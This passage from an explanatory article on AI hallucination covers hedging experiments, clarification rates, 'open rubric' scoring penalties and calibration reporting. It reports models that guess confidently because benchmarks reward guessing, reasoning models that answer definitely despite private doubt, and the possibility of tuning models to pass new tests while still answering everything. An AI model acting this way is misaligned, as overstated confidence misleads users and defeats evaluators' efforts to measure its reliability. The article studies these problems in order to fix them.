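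| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI's own confidence was low | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

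With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The exact description alone helped them significantly, because they could compare it with what the person had asked for.

Well-placed hedges helped further. Acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell significantly, from 59% to 34% (p = 0.014). Right moves were never hedged in this version, and acceptance of them fell only from 79% to 74%, which was not significant. The researchers knew the right answers when they placed the hedges, so the result shows how much good hedging could achieve, not what a real assistant would do.

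When the AI's own confidence determined the hedges, some right moves received one, and acceptance of those moves fell from 87% to 49%. This large drop comes from only 13 moves, and the researchers did not test it for significance. Acceptance of all right moves in this version fell by 18 points (p = 0.09) and acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41% (p = 0.22), but neither fall was significant. The evidence is stronger that the two kinds of hedging differ. People accepted right moves 37 points more often than wrong ones with well-placed hedges but only 10 points more often with the AI's own hedges, and the difference between those gaps was significant.

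The AI's own hedges were close to random. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. The experiment is therefore better evidence about uninformative hedges than about hedges in general. A model that could better tell its right moves from its wrong ones could get closer to the well-placed version. Lowering a model's confidence across the board, as many simple corrections do, would not achieve this.

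An assistant that is unsure can also ask the user for the missing information. Poelitz and colleagues replayed the same instructions to three models. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and the newer GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. When GPT-5.5 did choose a piece, it still chose the wrong one about a third of the time. GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where the AI in the original recording had made a mistake as on other turns (22% against 11%, p = 0.02), so it was at least partly asking at the right times.

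### Whether changing the tests would be enough

Kalai and colleagues proposed stated penalties in September 2025. In a post on OpenAI's website, they add that a few new tests of uncertainty won't be enough, because the main scoreboards would go on rewarding guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, develops the proposal and calls a scoring rule stated in the question an "open rubric".

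Their example of the problem compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy and would rank above it on that measure. When the models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

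Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rule affects which methods a developer would adopt. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With stated penalties, it improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, they used a different method, in which the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

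Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, doubts that companies would accept the remedy. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Xing argues that users expect a confident answer to almost any question and would soon abandon an assistant that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. Xing also argues that measuring uncertainty takes much more computation.

The objection about extra computation applies to methods that need several answers to each question, like the one Kalai and colleagues tested. It is weaker against Reinforced Hesitation and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which add the computation during training.

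The objection about users is harder to settle. The adviser experiments and the bias of reward models against hedging both suggest that people prefer confident answers. But the 30% figure is hypothetical, and how often a model would abstain depends on the questions. In the mathematics experiment, declining about 6% of problems removed nearly half of the errors. In medicine, the small model had to decline 46% of questions to cut its errors by a little more than half. The puzzle experiment is somewhat encouraging, since people still accepted most right moves when the hedges were well placed, but it measured what people would do with an answer, not whether they would come back to the assistant. A direct test would let people use a cautious or a bold assistant for several weeks and record which one they kept using.

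Open rubrics also test a model only under a stated scoring rule, so both sides could be right. They reward a model for guessing when the instructions call for a guess and for declining when the stated penalty for errors is high. Ordinary users don't state a penalty, so a company could train a model to do well on the new tests and still sell them an assistant that answers everything. We don't know whether caution learned from stated penalties would carry over to ordinary conversation, and the weak carry-over in Moon's experiments gives some reason for doubt.

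Better benchmarks would also leave preference training as it is, so developers would probably have to repair their reward models as well.

### What benchmarks and developers report

According to *Why AI keeps making up facts*, a post from the United Nations University, the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining include GPQA and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), SWE-bench (software repair) and MATH.

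A few tests treat errors and abstentions differently. The recent "net score" gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than plain accuracy but point out that it fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for every use. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark that Mohamadi and colleagues cite, uses unanswerable questions. Reasoning models tested on it often gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

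OpenAI has published a general ranking for its models that puts a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, call this ranking vague. It is compatible with any penalty above zero for wrong answers, so it doesn't settle whether a model that is 70% sure should answer.

Published figures on calibration are scarcer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report included such figures, but later releases did not. The review was meant as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

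Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a column for calibration, and reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw in a paper. Adding the column would be easy for tests with clear right answers. The Brier score would be better than expected calibration error, which doesn't measure whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

Neither measure covers abstention, so developers could also publish the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines to answer. Anyone could then calculate the model's score with whatever penalty suits their use, as in the mathematics table above.
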